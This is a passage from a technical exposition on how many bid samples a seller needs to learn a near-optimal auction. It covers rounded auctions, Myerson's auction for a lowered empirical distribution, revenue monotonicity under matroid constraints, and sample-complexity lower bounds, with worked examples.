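The count of inputs is a slight overestimate, which leaves room for $A^\circ$.

Take two bidders with values up to 1, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, and suppose both can win a full unit, so that $R=2$. The factor in front is 3,200, and the bracket is $\ln80+\ln20+20\ln(N+1)$, or about $7.4+20\ln(N+1)$. $N$ appears on both sides, so we solve for it by trial. At $N=901{,}000$ the logarithm is about 13.7 and the bracket is about 281.6, and 3,200 times this is about 901,000. The seller therefore needs about 900,000 records per bidder. Doubling $N$ would add only 14 to the bracket, but would raise $\varepsilon^2N/(8R^2)$ from 282 to 563. The sharper form of the inequality we used for rounded auctions, with 2 in place of 8, reduces the requirement to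 about 200,000.

The 0.1 in this calculation is both the grid width and the tolerance for each comparison. The total loss is guaranteed to be at most $(k+2)\varepsilon=0.4$, which is a lot when the highest possible revenue is 2. To lower this bound to 0.1, the seller has to set $\varepsilon$ to 0.025, and the same formula then gives about 75 million records per bidder.

The constraint affects the result only through the total amount the seller can allocate. For the shared resource, the two shares can add up to at most $\sqrt2$, so $R=\sqrt2$. This reduces the number of records from 900,000 to about 426,000, even though the auction now has infinitely many possible allocations.

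For the five-bidder public project with $H=10$ and a total loss of 0.1, the sharper inequality gives a requirement of about 2.4 trillion records per bidder. Gonczarowski and Nisan's rounded auctions needed 7.5 quadrillion because their determinant argument gives a much longer list. If the seller chooses the tolerance separately from the grid width, the requirement grows like $H^3nk^3/\varepsilon^3$, ignoring logarithms, where $\varepsilon$ is now the total loss. For one item, this matches the bound of Devanur and colleagues, but their count of rankings is still better. With two bidders and ten grid values each, the logarithm of the number of rankings is about 60, compared with 274 for the number of inputs.

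### Rounding before designing the auction

Rounding bids down can greatly reduce revenue if the seller designed her auction for unrounded values. In Gonczarowski and Nisan's example, where Ben's value is uniform on [0,2] and Anna's always lies between 0.9 and 1, a seller who rounds down bids in such an auction earns only 0.5.

With the same distributions, suppose the seller rounds first and then designs the auction. Anna's rounded value is always 0.9, so her virtual value is also 0.9. Ben's rounded value $w$ is equally likely to be 0, 0.1, …, 1.9, and his virtual value is $2w-1.9$. If ties go to Anna, the auction sells to Ben for 1.5 when he bids at least that much, and otherwise to Anna for 0.9. Its expected revenue is $0.25\cdot1.5+0.75\cdot0.9=1.05$, compared with about 1.055 for the best auction for the exact values.

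Both sellers round the same bids in the same way. The first seller's auction depends on where Anna's value lies between 0.9 and 1, but rounding removes this information. The second seller's auction doesn't use it, because she designed the auction for the distribution of the rounded bids.

### Exact truthfulness from a theorem about many items

Gonczarowski and Weinberg's main theorem also applies when each bidder has $m$ independent numbers, such as his values for $m$ different items, and it allows any set of outcomes. It assumes only that a small change in one of a bidder's numbers makes a correspondingly small change in his value for any outcome. The procedure is the same as above, with one table of counts for each bidder and item, and the number of samples is still polynomial in $n$, $m$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

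In this setting the learned auction is only approximately truthful, and only on average over the other bidders' values. A bidder can gain a little on average by lying.

The optimal auction for several items may make honest reporting a bidder's best choice only on average over the other bidders' values. Step 2 takes that average over the records, not the true distribution. To bound the difference between the two averages, Gonczarowski and Weinberg extend the union bound to every bidder's average utility from every possible report. This adds $n\lceil H/\varepsilon\rceil^{2m}$ comparisons for each auction. The number is large but doesn't depend on $N$, and its logarithm is small.

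Rounding can also make lying profitable. Suppose a bidder can buy item 1 for 0.3 or item 2 for 0.1, and the auction rounds values down to multiples of 0.1. A bidder with values 0.8 and 0.6 is indifferent between the items, and the auction gives him item 1. A bidder with values 0.81 and 0.69 also gets item 1, because his values round to the same numbers. His utility is 0.51, but if he claimed a value of 0.7 for item 2, he would get that item and a utility of 0.59.

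Neither problem arises when each bidder's value is a single number. Myerson's auction is truthful whatever the others bid, so it stays truthful whichever distribution the seller used to build it. Rounding bids also preserves truthfulness if the payments are set correctly. Suppose a bidder wins if his bid, rounded down to a grid of width 0.2, is at least 0.8. If only values on the grid were possible, a price of 0.7 would also make it optimal for him to bid truthfully, because a bidder with value 0.6 wouldn't want to pay 0.7. But a bidder with value 0.75 would then gain by bidding 0.8. Applying the payment formula to all bids, not just those on the grid, sets the price at 0.8 and removes that gain. Gonczarowski and Weinberg point out that the rounded auction is exactly truthful because its allocation rule is monotone and its payments satisfy the formula.

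Using one number per bidder also gives a much tighter bound on the loss. In the general proof, $A^\circ$ keeps the payments of the optimal auction, apart from a small discount, and so is only approximately truthful. To compare it with the best truthful auction, Gonczarowski and Weinberg use a theorem of Rubinstein and Weinberg, which adds a term of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ to the bound. For two bidders with one number each, values up to 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the general bound is 3.75, which is more than the maximum possible revenue of 2. The exactly truthful version of $A^\circ$ avoids the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ term and gives a bound of 0.4.

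With one bidder and many items, a method that Gonczarowski and Weinberg trace back to Nisan also restores exact truthfulness. The seller lowers every price by a fraction $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and lets the bidder choose. Before the discount, the bidder could gain at most $\varepsilon$ by switching to a cheaper option. If that option is cheaper by more than $\sqrt\varepsilon$, its discount is smaller by more than $\varepsilon$, so the bidder no longer gains by switching. With several bidders and items, the known conversion needs a number of samples exponential in the number of items, and whether polynomially many are enough was still open in 2018.

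### Running the auction efficiently

The general theorem gives no efficient algorithm, because step 2 requires the optimal auction for several items. In 2018 nobody knew how to compute even a nearly optimal one in polynomial time, even when the distributions were given. When a single number describes each bidder, Elkind's algorithm computes the virtual values quickly from the table of counts. Gonczarowski and Weinberg therefore describe the single-parameter version as efficient for every $X$ inside $[0,1]^n$.

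After learning the virtual values, the seller must still search $X$ for the best allocation for every bid profile. To compute the payments, she must repeat the search for each lower grid value of each winner, which takes up to $n\lceil H/\varepsilon\rceil$ more searches. These searches are easy for the shared resource, where the best shares have a simple formula, but not for a large knapsack. Running the auction in polynomial time therefore requires what Gonczarowski and Nisan call a tractable constraint. Without that condition, the result only bounds the number of samples.

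Counting inputs helps with hard constraints too. Suppose the seller replaces the exact search with a monotone approximation algorithm that always finds at least $1/C$ of the highest total virtual value. Gonczarowski and Nisan had to check that such an algorithm could produce only a limited number of rounded auctions. Here that is automatic, because any deterministic algorithm produces at most one auction per table of counts, however much information it takes from the virtual values. The chain of inequalities above then gives at least

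$$\frac{\mathrm{Opt}}{C}-(k+2)\varepsilon ,$$

where Opt is the optimal revenue for $F$. Gonczarowski and Weinberg prove a similar result for many items, where any polynomial-time algorithm that earns a constant fraction of the optimal revenue on known distributions can replace the optimiser.

### When item values are correlated

The general theorem requires each bidder's values for different items to be independent. Without this assumption, finding a nearly optimal auction can take a number of samples exponential in the number of items, as Dughmi, Han and Nisan proved in 2014. According to Gonczarowski and Weinberg, this is true even for a single bidder whose value for a bundle is the sum of his values for its items. Cai and Daskalakis (2017), in *Learning Multi-item Auctions with (or without) Samples*, cite the same work for the case where a single bidder wants at most one item and the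 auction need only be approximately optimal.

The difficulty comes from the size of the table of counts. Suppose there are 20 items and the bidder values each at either 0 or 1. If the values are independent, 20 numbers describe his records, one for each item. If they are correlated, the seller has to estimate the probability of each of $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million, and a thousand records contain at most 0.1 per cent of them.

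A method has to use independence to avoid this exponential growth, and bounds based on pseudo-dimension don't use it because they hold for every joint distribution. Cai and Daskalakis give the example of auctions that charge each bidder an entry fee, then sell each item to its highest bidder at the second-highest bid. The pseudo-dimension of this class is exponential in the number of bidders. They prove that polynomially many samples are still enough when item values are independent, using a convergence bound for product distributions. Their auctions are simpler than Gonczarowski and Weinberg's, and the seller can find them in polynomial time when bidders have additive values, but they guarantee only a constant fraction of the optimal revenue.

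Limited correlation is less of a problem. If each bidder's $m$ items come in pairs, with correlation only within a pair, the seller needs a table of $\lceil H/\varepsilon\rceil^2$ counts for each pair. The number of inputs is then at most

$$(N+1)^{\,n\cdot\frac m2\cdot\lceil H/\varepsilon\rceil^2},$$

and the number of samples is still polynomial. If all of a bidder's item values are correlated but different bidders are independent, the exponent becomes $n\lceil H/\varepsilon\rceil^m$. (Gonczarowski and Weinberg print this with $n$ and $m$ exchanged, but their conclusion fits the formula given here.) The number of samples is then polynomial in the number of bidders and exponential in the number of items.

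## Designing the auction for an underestimate of the values

Level auctions, rounded auctions and rounded records all prevent overfitting by limiting the number of auctions the seller could end up with, but the size of that list adds a factor of $1/\varepsilon$ to the number of records she needs. In Guo and colleagues' method, which needs no such list, the seller runs Myerson's auction for a distribution that she has deliberately set a little too low.

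With one bidder, a price that is 1 per cent too low costs at most 1 per cent of the revenue, because the bidder still buys whenever she would have bought at the right price. A price that is 1 per cent too high can cost all of it. For example, if the bidder's value is always 1, a price of 1.01 never sells. The same asymmetry applies to estimates of the value distribution. If $F$ dominates $G$, meaning that a value drawn from $F$ is at least as likely to exceed any given number as a value drawn from $G$, then every price earns at least as much on $F$ as on $G$. A seller who picks the best price for an underestimate of the distribution therefore earns at least what she expects.

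### Lowering the selling probabilities

Let values lie between 0 and 1. For each bidder and each value $v$, the seller finds the share $\hat q$ of his $N$ records that exceed $v$, and replaces it with

$$\tilde q=\max\Big\{0,\ \hat q-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat q(1-\hat q)L}{N}}-\frac{4L}{N}\Big\},\qquad L=\ln\frac{2nN}{\delta}.$$

The lowered shares define a new distribution for each bidder, with the missing probability moved to lower values and ultimately to 0. The product of these distributions is the dominated empirical distribution $\tilde F$. The seller runs Myerson's auction for $\tilde F$, computing the virtual values with Elkind's algorithm.

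The square root is the usual sampling error of a share, $\sqrt{\hat q(1-\hat q)/N}$, multiplied by $\sqrt{2L}$ so that the margin is wide enough for all bidders and all values at once. The last term covers rare values and allows for the seller using $\hat q$ in place of the unknown true probability. Guo and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which gives tighter bounds than Hoeffding's when the variance is small, to show that the true distribution $F$ dominates $\tilde F$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

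Take one bidder, $\delta=0.05$ and a price that 10 per cent of the samples exceed.

| Samples | Square-root term | Last term | Lowered selling probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.37 points | 4.24 points | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 1.52 points | 0.52 points | 8.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.52 points | 0.06 points | 9.4% |

With 1,000 samples, the highest 80 or so drop out altogether, so a single extreme record has no influence.

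Roughgarden and Schrijvers subtracted the same margin at every value, but here the margin narrows at values that few samples exceed. For a price that 1 per cent of 100,000 samples exceed, the margin is 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.43 under their formula.

The lowered probabilities make the seller underestimate her revenue, but they cost her little of it. Suppose 1,000 samples happened to match the uniform distribution on [0,1] exactly. The seller would charge 0.44 instead of the optimal 0.5 and expect to earn 0.196. She would actually earn 0.246, while the optimal price would earn 0.25.

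### Higher values and lower revenue

With several bidders, higher values can reduce revenue. Chen and colleagues give the example of an auction that offers an item to Alice for 1 dollar and, if she refuses, to Bob for 10. If Alice's value is 0 and Bob's is 10, the auction earns 10 dollars, but if Alice's value rises to 1, it earns 1 dollar.

Nobody who knew those values would choose that auction, so the useful question concerns only optimal auctions. Write $A_G$ for Myerson's auction for a product distribution $G$, and $\mathrm{Opt}(G)$ for what it earns on $G$. A constraint satisfies strong revenue monotonicity if, whenever a product distribution $F$ dominates $G$,

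$$\mathrm{Rev}(A_G,F)\ \ge\ \mathrm{Opt}(G).$$

A weaker property, $\mathrm{Opt}(F)\ge\mathrm{Opt}(G)$, holds for every constraint. It doesn't help the seller directly, because $\mathrm{Opt}(F)$ is the revenue of the auction she would run if she knew $F$.

Under strong revenue monotonicity, the auction designed for $\tilde F$ earns at least $\mathrm{Opt}(\tilde F)$ on new bidders whenever $F$ dominates $\tilde F$. The seller can compute $\mathrm{Opt}(\tilde F)$ from her records, and this guarantee doesn't require uniform convergence.

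### Why matroids have the property

Devanur and colleagues introduced the property and warned against trying to prove it by raising one bidder's values at a time, because revenue can fall at one of the steps. Suppose Anna's value is uniform on [0,1] and Ben's is uniform on [0,2]. The optimal auction earns 0.646. If all of Ben's values below 1.2 rise to 1.2, the same auction earns about 0.99. If Anna's value then rises to 1 as well, revenue falls to about 0.92, which is still above 0.646. It falls because Anna now wins when Ben bids 1.2, and she pays only 0.7.

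In their own proof for one item, an opponent picks the worst distribution that dominates $G$, or a mixture of such distributions. A minimax theorem reduces the claim to showing that no mixture has a lower optimal revenue than $G$. They infer this from the weaker property, but that property covers only product distributions, and in a mixture of product distributions the bidders' values are generally correlated. The same inference would prove strong monotonicity for every constraint, but strong monotonicity fails for some constraints. The theorem is still correct and has a direct proof.

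The auction uses each bidder's ironed virtual value, computed from $G$. Let $\tilde s_i(t)$ be the probability that bidder $i$'s ironed virtual value exceeds $t$ when his value is drawn from $G$, and let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that this same virtual value exceeds $t$ when his value is drawn from $F$. Since $F$ dominates $G$, $s_i(t)\ge\tilde s_i(t)$.

1. Suppose the highest virtual value among $i$'s rivals is $\tau$, or 0 if they are all negative. Bidder $i$ wins at the price $p$ where his virtual value reaches $\tau$, and $p\ge\tau$ because a virtual value never exceeds the value. On $G$, this price earns the expected virtual value of the bids that meet it, which is $\tau\,\tilde s_i(\tau)+\int_\tau^\infty\tilde s_i(t)\,dt$. On $F$ he buys more often, and every extra sale brings in at least $\tau$, so the price earns at least
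$$\tau\,s_i(\tau)+\int_\tau^\infty\tilde s_i(t)\,dt .$$
2. Average over the rivals' values, which come from $F$, and add up the bidders. The terms $\tau\,s_i(\tau)$ sum to the expected second-highest virtual value, counting negative ones as 0. That is the integral over $t$ of the probability that at least two bidders are above $t$. The remaining terms give the integral of $\sum_i\tilde s_i(t)\Pr[\text{no rival of } i \text{ is above } t]$.
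3. $\mathrm{Opt}(G)$ is the integral of the probability that at least one bidder is above $t$ when values come from $G$. Draw both sets of values together, so that each bidder's value from $F$ is at least his value from $G$. If somebody is above $t$ under $G$, he is also above it under $F$. Either he has company there, and the probability of at least two bidders covers the event, or all his rivals are below $t$, and the sum over $i$ covers it.

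For a matroid, let $\tilde S$ be the set of bidders above $t$ under $G$, and $S$ the larger set above $t$ under $F$. The rank of $S$ is the size of its largest allowed subset, and the greedy rule always admits that many bidders from $S$. The same steps show that revenue is at least the integral over $t$ of the expected difference between the rank of $S$ and the number of bidders in $S$ but not in $\tilde S$ whose removal on its own would lower that rank. Removing all of these bidders lowers the rank by exactly their number and leaves a set that still contains $\tilde S$. The difference is therefore at least the rank of $\tilde S$, whose expected value integrates to $\mathrm{Opt}(G)$.

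### Bidders who pay less when they value more

Under a matroid constraint, a rival's higher bid never lowers the price a winner pays. In the hall, where A excludes B and C, a higher bid from C can lower B's price, because B can then bid less and still outbid A together with C.

Chen and colleagues turn this into a counterexample. A's value is always 0.5. Under $G$, B and C each have value 1 with probability 0.1 and value 0.1 otherwise. Their virtual values are 1 at the high value and 0 at the low one, so B and C win together whenever at least one of them has the high value.

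| Values of B and C | Probability under $G$ | Winners | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0.1 | 0.81 | A | 0.5 |
| one 1, the other 0.1 | 0.18 | B and C | 1 + 0.1 |
| both 1 | 0.01 | B and C | 0.1 + 0.1 |

If only B has the high value, he would lose by bidding less, so he pays 1. If both B and C have it, one high value is enough to beat A, so each pays only 0.1. Expected revenue on $G$ is 0.605. If B and C always have value 1, the auction earns 0.2, although the seller could earn 2 by charging each of them 1.

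The result doesn't depend on the virtual value being exactly 0. With a low value of 0.11, revenue still falls from 0.607 to 0.22. If both the low value and the probability of the high value shrink towards 0, revenue on $G$ stays above 0.5 while revenue on the higher distribution goes to 0, so no constant fraction of the revenue is guaranteed. With several copies of the hall side by side, the loss grows in proportion to the rank.

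The bridge that serves both Anna and Ben or nobody has the same weakness. Suppose each independently has value 1 with probability 0.1 and value 0.05 otherwise. The optimal auction builds the bridge if at least one of them bids 1, and earns 0.19 in expectation. If both always have value 1, the same auction earns only 0.1.

Chen and colleagues prove that, among downward-closed families of winning sets, exactly the matroids satisfy strong revenue monotonicity. In a downward-closed family that isn't a matroid, there are an allowed set $S'$ and a larger allowed set $S$ such that no member of $S$ outside $S'$ can join $S'$. They choose such a pair with $S$ larger by one member and with as much overlap as possible. Then they set the values so that everything except the hall drops out:

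- Bidders in both sets always have value 1, and bidders in neither set always have value 0.
- One bidder who is only in $S'$ plays A, and two who are only in $S$ play B and C, with the values above divided by $n$.
- Everybody else always has value $1/n$.

The bidders in both $S$ and $S'$ then always win. An allowed set that mixes bidders from the two sides is too small to be worth choosing, because otherwise it could replace $S$ or $S'$ and increase the overlap. The seller therefore always chooses between $S'$ and $S$, that is, between A and the pair B and C, and revenue falls as before. Some constraints that are not downward-closed still have the property, such as a matroid with an extra bidder whom the seller must always serve.

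### Underestimates that are close

In the counterexample, $F$ is far above $G$. Suppose instead that B and C have value 1 with probability $q$. The auction designed for $q=0.1$ earns $0.5+1.2q-1.5q^2$, which is at least 0.605, its revenue at $q=0.1$, for all $q$ from 0.1 to 0.7. An estimate from many records should be much closer to the true value than 0.1 is to 0.7.

Let $q_i(v)$ and $\tilde q_i(v)$ be the probabilities that bidder $i$'s value exceeds $v$ under $F$ and $G$, let $k$ be the rank, and let $\eta=\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{nk})$. Chen and colleagues call the distributions $\varepsilon$-close if, for every bidder and value,

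$$|q_i-\tilde q_i|\ \le\ \eta\sqrt{\min\{q_i(1-q_i),\ \tilde q_i(1-\tilde q_i)\}}+2\eta^2 .$$

Their approximate version of strong revenue monotonicity says that if $F$ dominates $G$ and the two are $\varepsilon$-close, then

$$\mathrm{Rev}(A_G,F)\ \ge\ \mathrm{Opt}(G)-\varepsilon .$$

The proof compares revenue with the virtual values $\varphi_i$ computed from $G$, which decide the winners.

1. Replace each bidder's value from $G$ with the value at the same rank in $F$. No $\varphi_i$ falls, and the auction picks the allocation with the highest total, so the expected total on $F$ is at least $\mathrm{Opt}(G)$.
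2. That total overstates the revenue on $F$, because the virtual values belong to $G$. Fix the other bids, and let $p$ be bidder $i$'s price, which he meets with probability $\theta$ under $F$ and $\tilde\theta$ under $G$. He pays $p\theta$ on average under $F$. The virtual value he contributes is
$$p\tilde\theta+\varphi_i(p)(\theta-\tilde\theta)+\int_p^1(q_i-\tilde q_i)\,d\varphi_i .$$
Since $\varphi_i(p)\le p$, the first two terms are at most $p\theta$. If $\varphi_i(p)\ge0$, then $\varphi_i$ rises by at most 1 above $p$, so the integral is at most the largest gap between $q_i$ and $\tilde q_i$ there, which is at most $\eta\sqrt\theta+2\eta^2$.
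3. Add up the bidders. The expected sum of the $\theta$'s is the expected number of winners, which is at most $k$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected sum of the $\sqrt\theta$'s is at most $\sqrt{nk}$. The total overstatement is therefore at most $\eta\sqrt{nk}+2n\eta^2$, which is $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon^2/(2k)$ and so at most $\varepsilon$.

A small rank helps because bidders who rarely win have small errors. The seller's margin should therefore narrow for rare values. If the gap between $q_i$ and $\tilde q_i$ could be as large as $\varepsilon/\sqrt{nk}$ at every value, the bound would be $\sqrt{n/k}$ times larger, or ten times larger for one item and a hundred bidders.

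Chen and colleagues state the theorem for every constraint, but step 2 requires $\varphi_i(p)\ge0$. This condition always holds for downward-closed constraints, because the seller can drop a bidder with a negative virtual value. It can fail for the bridge, where $\varphi_i$ may increase from far below 0, and they don't treat this case separately in their proof.

The missing term is manageable if the seller may serve nobody. With all-or-nothing allocations, no winner's virtual value is below $-k$, because the other winners' virtual values total less than $k$. The revenue curve implies that a bidder has a virtual value of $-m$ or less with probability at most $1/m$, so the gap between $q_i$ and $\tilde q_i$ there is at most $\eta/\sqrt m+2\eta^2$. Integrating this up to $m=k$ adds about $2\eta\sqrt k$ per affected bidder. A bidder who can win with a virtual value below $-2$ wins at least half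 the time, so on average there are at most $2k$ of them. The total loss is at most $(2\sqrt k+4)\varepsilon$. For constraints on shares, the same calculation gives a loss of order $\varepsilon\sqrt k$, up to a logarithmic term.

The optimal revenue for the underestimate, $\mathrm{Opt}(G)$, is also below $\mathrm{Opt}(F)$. For downward-closed constraints, Chen and colleagues bound this difference by $\varepsilon$ too. On bidders from $G$, they run an auction that offers each bidder the price $A_F$ would set if his rivals had the values at the same ranks in $F$. Bidders face the same prices as in $A_F$ and meet them slightly less often. Every winner would also have won in $A_F$, so the set of winners is still allowed. In total, $A_G$ earns at least $\mathrm{Opt}(F)-2\varepsilon$ on $F$. The seller's $\tilde F$ is close enough once $N$ is of order $nk/\varepsilon^2$, up to a logarithmic factor.

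### Estimates that may be too high

Chen and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't require $F$ to dominate $G$. The two distributions must then be closer, to within

$$\varepsilon'=\frac{c\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{k\log(nk/\varepsilon)}}$$

for a small constant $c$, and again $\mathrm{Rev}(A_G,F)\ge\mathrm{Opt}(G)-\varepsilon$.

The proof introduces a third distribution, $F^+$, by raising the selling probabilities of $F$ just enough for $F^+$ to dominate $G$. Since $F^+$ and $G$ are still close, the previous result applies to them. Even the larger loss of order $\varepsilon'\sqrt k$ for constraints like the bridge is only a small fraction of $\varepsilon$. The remaining step is to show that $A_G$ earns nearly as much on $F$ as on $F^+$.

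This step uses an idea that Guo and colleagues brought to upper bounds on sample complexity. If telling two distributions apart takes many samples, no auction can earn very different amounts on them. Otherwise the seller could tell them apart by running the auction a few times and comparing revenue. The Hellinger distance measures how easy two distributions are to tell apart, and its square adds up over independent bidders. Raising the selling probability $q$ by $\eta'\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, with $\eta'=\varepsilon'/(2\sqrt{nk})$, changes the density by a relative amount of order $\eta'/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Squaring this and averaging over $q$ gives a squared distance of about $\eta'^2$ times a logarithm for each bidder, and about $\varepsilon'^2/k$ times the logarithm for all $n$ bidders together.

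The mean of any quantity between 0 and 1 can differ between the two distributions by at most $\sqrt2$ times the Hellinger distance. Revenue can be as high as $k$, so the difference in revenue is of order

$$k\cdot\varepsilon'\sqrt{\frac{\log(nk/\varepsilon)}{k}}=c\,\varepsilon .$$

A high rank hurts here, because a rare profile on which the distributions differ can change revenue by as much as $k$.

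The factor $\sqrt k$ is necessary. Suppose a public project serves either all of a hundred bidders or nobody, and each bidder has value 0 with probability 0.5 per cent and value 1 otherwise. The seller believes that the probability of 0 is 0.4975 per cent, so her distributions are $\varepsilon$-close to the true ones for $\varepsilon=0.1$. In the optimal auction for either set of distributions, she builds only if everybody bids 1, and everybody then pays 1. She expects to earn about 60.73 but earns about 60.58 on average, so she loses 0.15, which is more than $\varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues show that the loss in examples of this kind is at least $\varepsilon\sqrt k/8$.

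### Does the plain empirical auction overfit?

Gonczarowski and Nisan rounded Myerson's auction for the plain product empirical distribution $\hat F$, but did not know whether the rounding was necessary when values are bounded. *Generalizing Complex Hypotheses on Product Distributions* showed that it is unnecessary for one item and for matroids, and the version without dominance extends this result to other constraints.

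Chen and colleagues use that version only for the lowered distribution $\tilde F$, but the same argument works for $\hat F$. Bernstein's inequality bounds the gap between $\hat F$ and $F$ in both directions. With about $nk^2/\varepsilon^2$ records per bidder, up to logarithms, the two distributions are $\varepsilon'$-close with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Rev}(A_{\hat F},F)&\ge\mathrm{Opt}(\hat F)-\varepsilon\\
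&\ge\mathrm{Rev}(A_F,\hat F)-\varepsilon\\
&\ge\mathrm{Opt}(F)-2\varepsilon .
\end{aligned}$$

The first step applies the theorem to the auction for $\hat F$ on bidders from $F$. The second holds because $A_{\hat F}$ is optimal for $\hat F$. The third applies the theorem with the two distributions exchanged.

With bounded values and polynomially many records, the plain empirical auction overfits by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, under any constraint that allows the seller to serve nobody. She can get within $2\varepsilon$ of the optimum without rounding the auction or lowering the distribution.

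With fewer records it can overfit, as it did when one record of 10 among five set the price. Its forecast, $\mathrm{Opt}(\hat F)$, is also too optimistic on average. The fixed auction $A_F$ earns $\mathrm{Opt}(F)$ on $\hat F$, averaged over the possible samples, and $A_{\hat F}$ always earns at least as much on $\hat F$ as $A_F$ does. The average of $\mathrm{Opt}(\hat F)$ is therefore at least the true optimum, which no auction can beat on new bidders. Under a matroid constraint, $\mathrm{Opt}(\tilde F)$ is a cautious forecast, because with probability at least $1-\delta$ the seller's auction for $\tilde F$ earns at least that much.

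The argument depends on the cap on values, and it needs $H^2$ times as many records if values can reach $H$. With no cap, the plain procedure can fail however many records the seller has. For the heavy-tailed bidder whose best price is 2, it sets the price at one of the few highest records about half the time. The lowered distribution drops those records, and Guo and colleagues prove that its auction comes within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for every regular distribution, given enough records.

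## How many samples each constraint requires

For values between 0 and 1 and an additive error of $\varepsilon$, Chen and colleagues prove that a seller who runs Myerson's auction for the lowered distribution $\tilde F$ needs, leaving out constants and logarithms, about

$$\frac{nk}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{samples per bidder under a matroid or downward-closed constraint,}\qquad \frac{nk^2}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{under an arbitrary one.}$$

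For each type of constraint, there are cases in which no method can improve on these formulas by more than logarithmic factors. With ten bidders, rank 5 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formulas give 5,000 and 25,000 samples before logarithms and constants. Including the logarithms, with $\delta=0.05$, raises these figures to about 46,000 and 1.4 million, still without the constants. The gap widens because the formula for arbitrary constraints has one more logarithm.

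The hall, where A cannot win alongside B or C, therefore needs no more samples than a matroid of the same rank, up to constant factors, even though it lacks strong revenue monotonicity.

Both bounds assume that no bidder receives more than one unit. If one bidder can receive up to $d$ units, the downward-closed bound becomes $nkd/\varepsilon^2$, while the arbitrary one stays at $nk^2/\varepsilon^2$. The two are equal when a single bidder can take the whole supply, so that $d=k$. The extra factor depends on how much one bidder can make the seller lose. Under a downward-closed constraint, she can leave him out and still serve the others, so she loses at most the sale of his units. If the constraint is all or nothing, one bidder with a low value can prevent every sale.

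### One low value that cancels every sale

Chen and colleagues base their lower bound on a constraint under which the seller either gives all $n$ bidders $k/n$ units each or sells nothing. With $n=10$ and $k=5$, each bidder gets half a unit or nobody gets anything. Each bidder's value is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise, where $p$ is 9 per cent for some bidders and 11 per cent for others. The seller doesn't know which bidders have which $p$.

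If everybody bids 1, she sells. The hard case is when Ben bids 0 and the other nine bid 1. A bidder's virtual value is 1 at the high value and $1-1/p$ at the low one, so Ben's is $-10.1$ if his $p$ is 9 per cent and $-8.1$ if it is 11 per cent. The other nine virtual values add up to 9, so she should sell if Ben's $p$ is 11 per cent but not if it is 9 per cent.

Suppose the other nine bidders all bid 1, and measure earnings in virtual values, which equal revenue on average. If the seller sells only when Ben also bids 1, she earns 5 with probability $1-p$, which averages 4.55 or 4.45 depending on $p$. If she sells whatever he bids, she earns 4.5. The wrong choice loses 0.05, or $k\,|p-1/n|$ in general. The decision about Ben puts the full 5 at risk, even though his own half unit can bring in at most 0.5.

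She has to tell a probability of 9 per cent from one of 11 per cent. The Hellinger distance $H(P,Q)$ between two distributions measures how hard this is:

$$H^2(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_v\Big(\sqrt{P(v)}-\sqrt{Q(v)}\Big)^2 .$$

The Hellinger distance $H$ between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no value can occur under both. For independent draws, $1-H^2$ for the whole sample is the product of the values of $1-H^2$ for each draw, so the squared distance between the distributions of $N$ samples is at most $N$ times the squared distance for one. The probability of any event differs between the two distributions by at most $\sqrt2\,H$.

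For Ben's two possible distributions, $H^2$ is about 0.00056. With 99 samples it is at most 0.055, so $\sqrt2\,H$ is just under one third. Whatever rule the seller uses, her probability of selling when only Ben bids 0 changes by less than a third between the two cases. Her error probabilities in the two cases therefore sum to at least two thirds. If a fair coin decides each bidder's type, she is wrong about Ben with probability at least one third.

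The other nine all bid 1 with probability $0.9^9\approx0.39$, so the mistakes about Ben cost the seller at least $\tfrac13\cdot0.05\cdot0.39\approx0.0065$ on average. The same holds for each of the ten bidders, so with fewer than 100 samples she loses at least 0.064 on average.

To get the general bound, let $g$ be the difference between $p$ and $1/n$. The total loss is proportional to $nkg$, and telling the types apart takes a number of samples proportional to $1/(ng^2)$. A loss of $\varepsilon$ corresponds to $g$ of order $\varepsilon/(nk)$, so the bound is of order $nk^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Chen and colleagues prove this for $\varepsilon\le 1/100$. The constant in their proof is roughly 1/80,000, so the theorem establishes how the requirement grows but is little guide to how many samples a particular seller needs.

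### Constraints that let the seller drop a bidder

If the seller could leave Ben out, she would sell to the nine others at a price of 1 and lose nothing by not knowing his type. Her remaining mistakes are in choosing which bidder to serve, and each costs only the difference between two bidders.

The matching lower bound for this case, by Guo and colleagues, uses $k$ identical copies and at least $2k$ bidders, $k$ of whom always have value 1/2. Each of the others usually has a value just above 1/2, but with probability $k/(2n)$ his value is 3/4 or 1. These other bidders are of two types. For $n=10$, $k=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the chance of 3/4 is 12.75 per cent for one type and 12.25 per cent for the other. The virtual value at 3/4 is therefore about 0.51 for the first type and 0.49 for the second, just above and just below the 0.5 of the bidders who always have value 1/2.

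Each mistake loses the seller about $\varepsilon/(2k)$, but a profile contains on the order of $k$ bidders about whom the seller can be mistaken, so the total loss is of order $\varepsilon$. The two types differ on a share $k/(2n)$ of the probability, by a factor of about $1\pm\varepsilon/k$, so telling them apart takes on the order of $\frac nk\cdot\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon^2}=nk/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

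Guo and colleagues' upper bound for matroids uses the same separation between bidders. They need to show that the optimal revenue hardly falls when every bidder's distribution is slightly lowered. If they lowered all the distributions at once, total revenue could again move by as much as $k$, and the bound would be $nk^2/\varepsilon^2$. They therefore divide the bidders into $k$ groups of $n/k$ and lower one group at a time.

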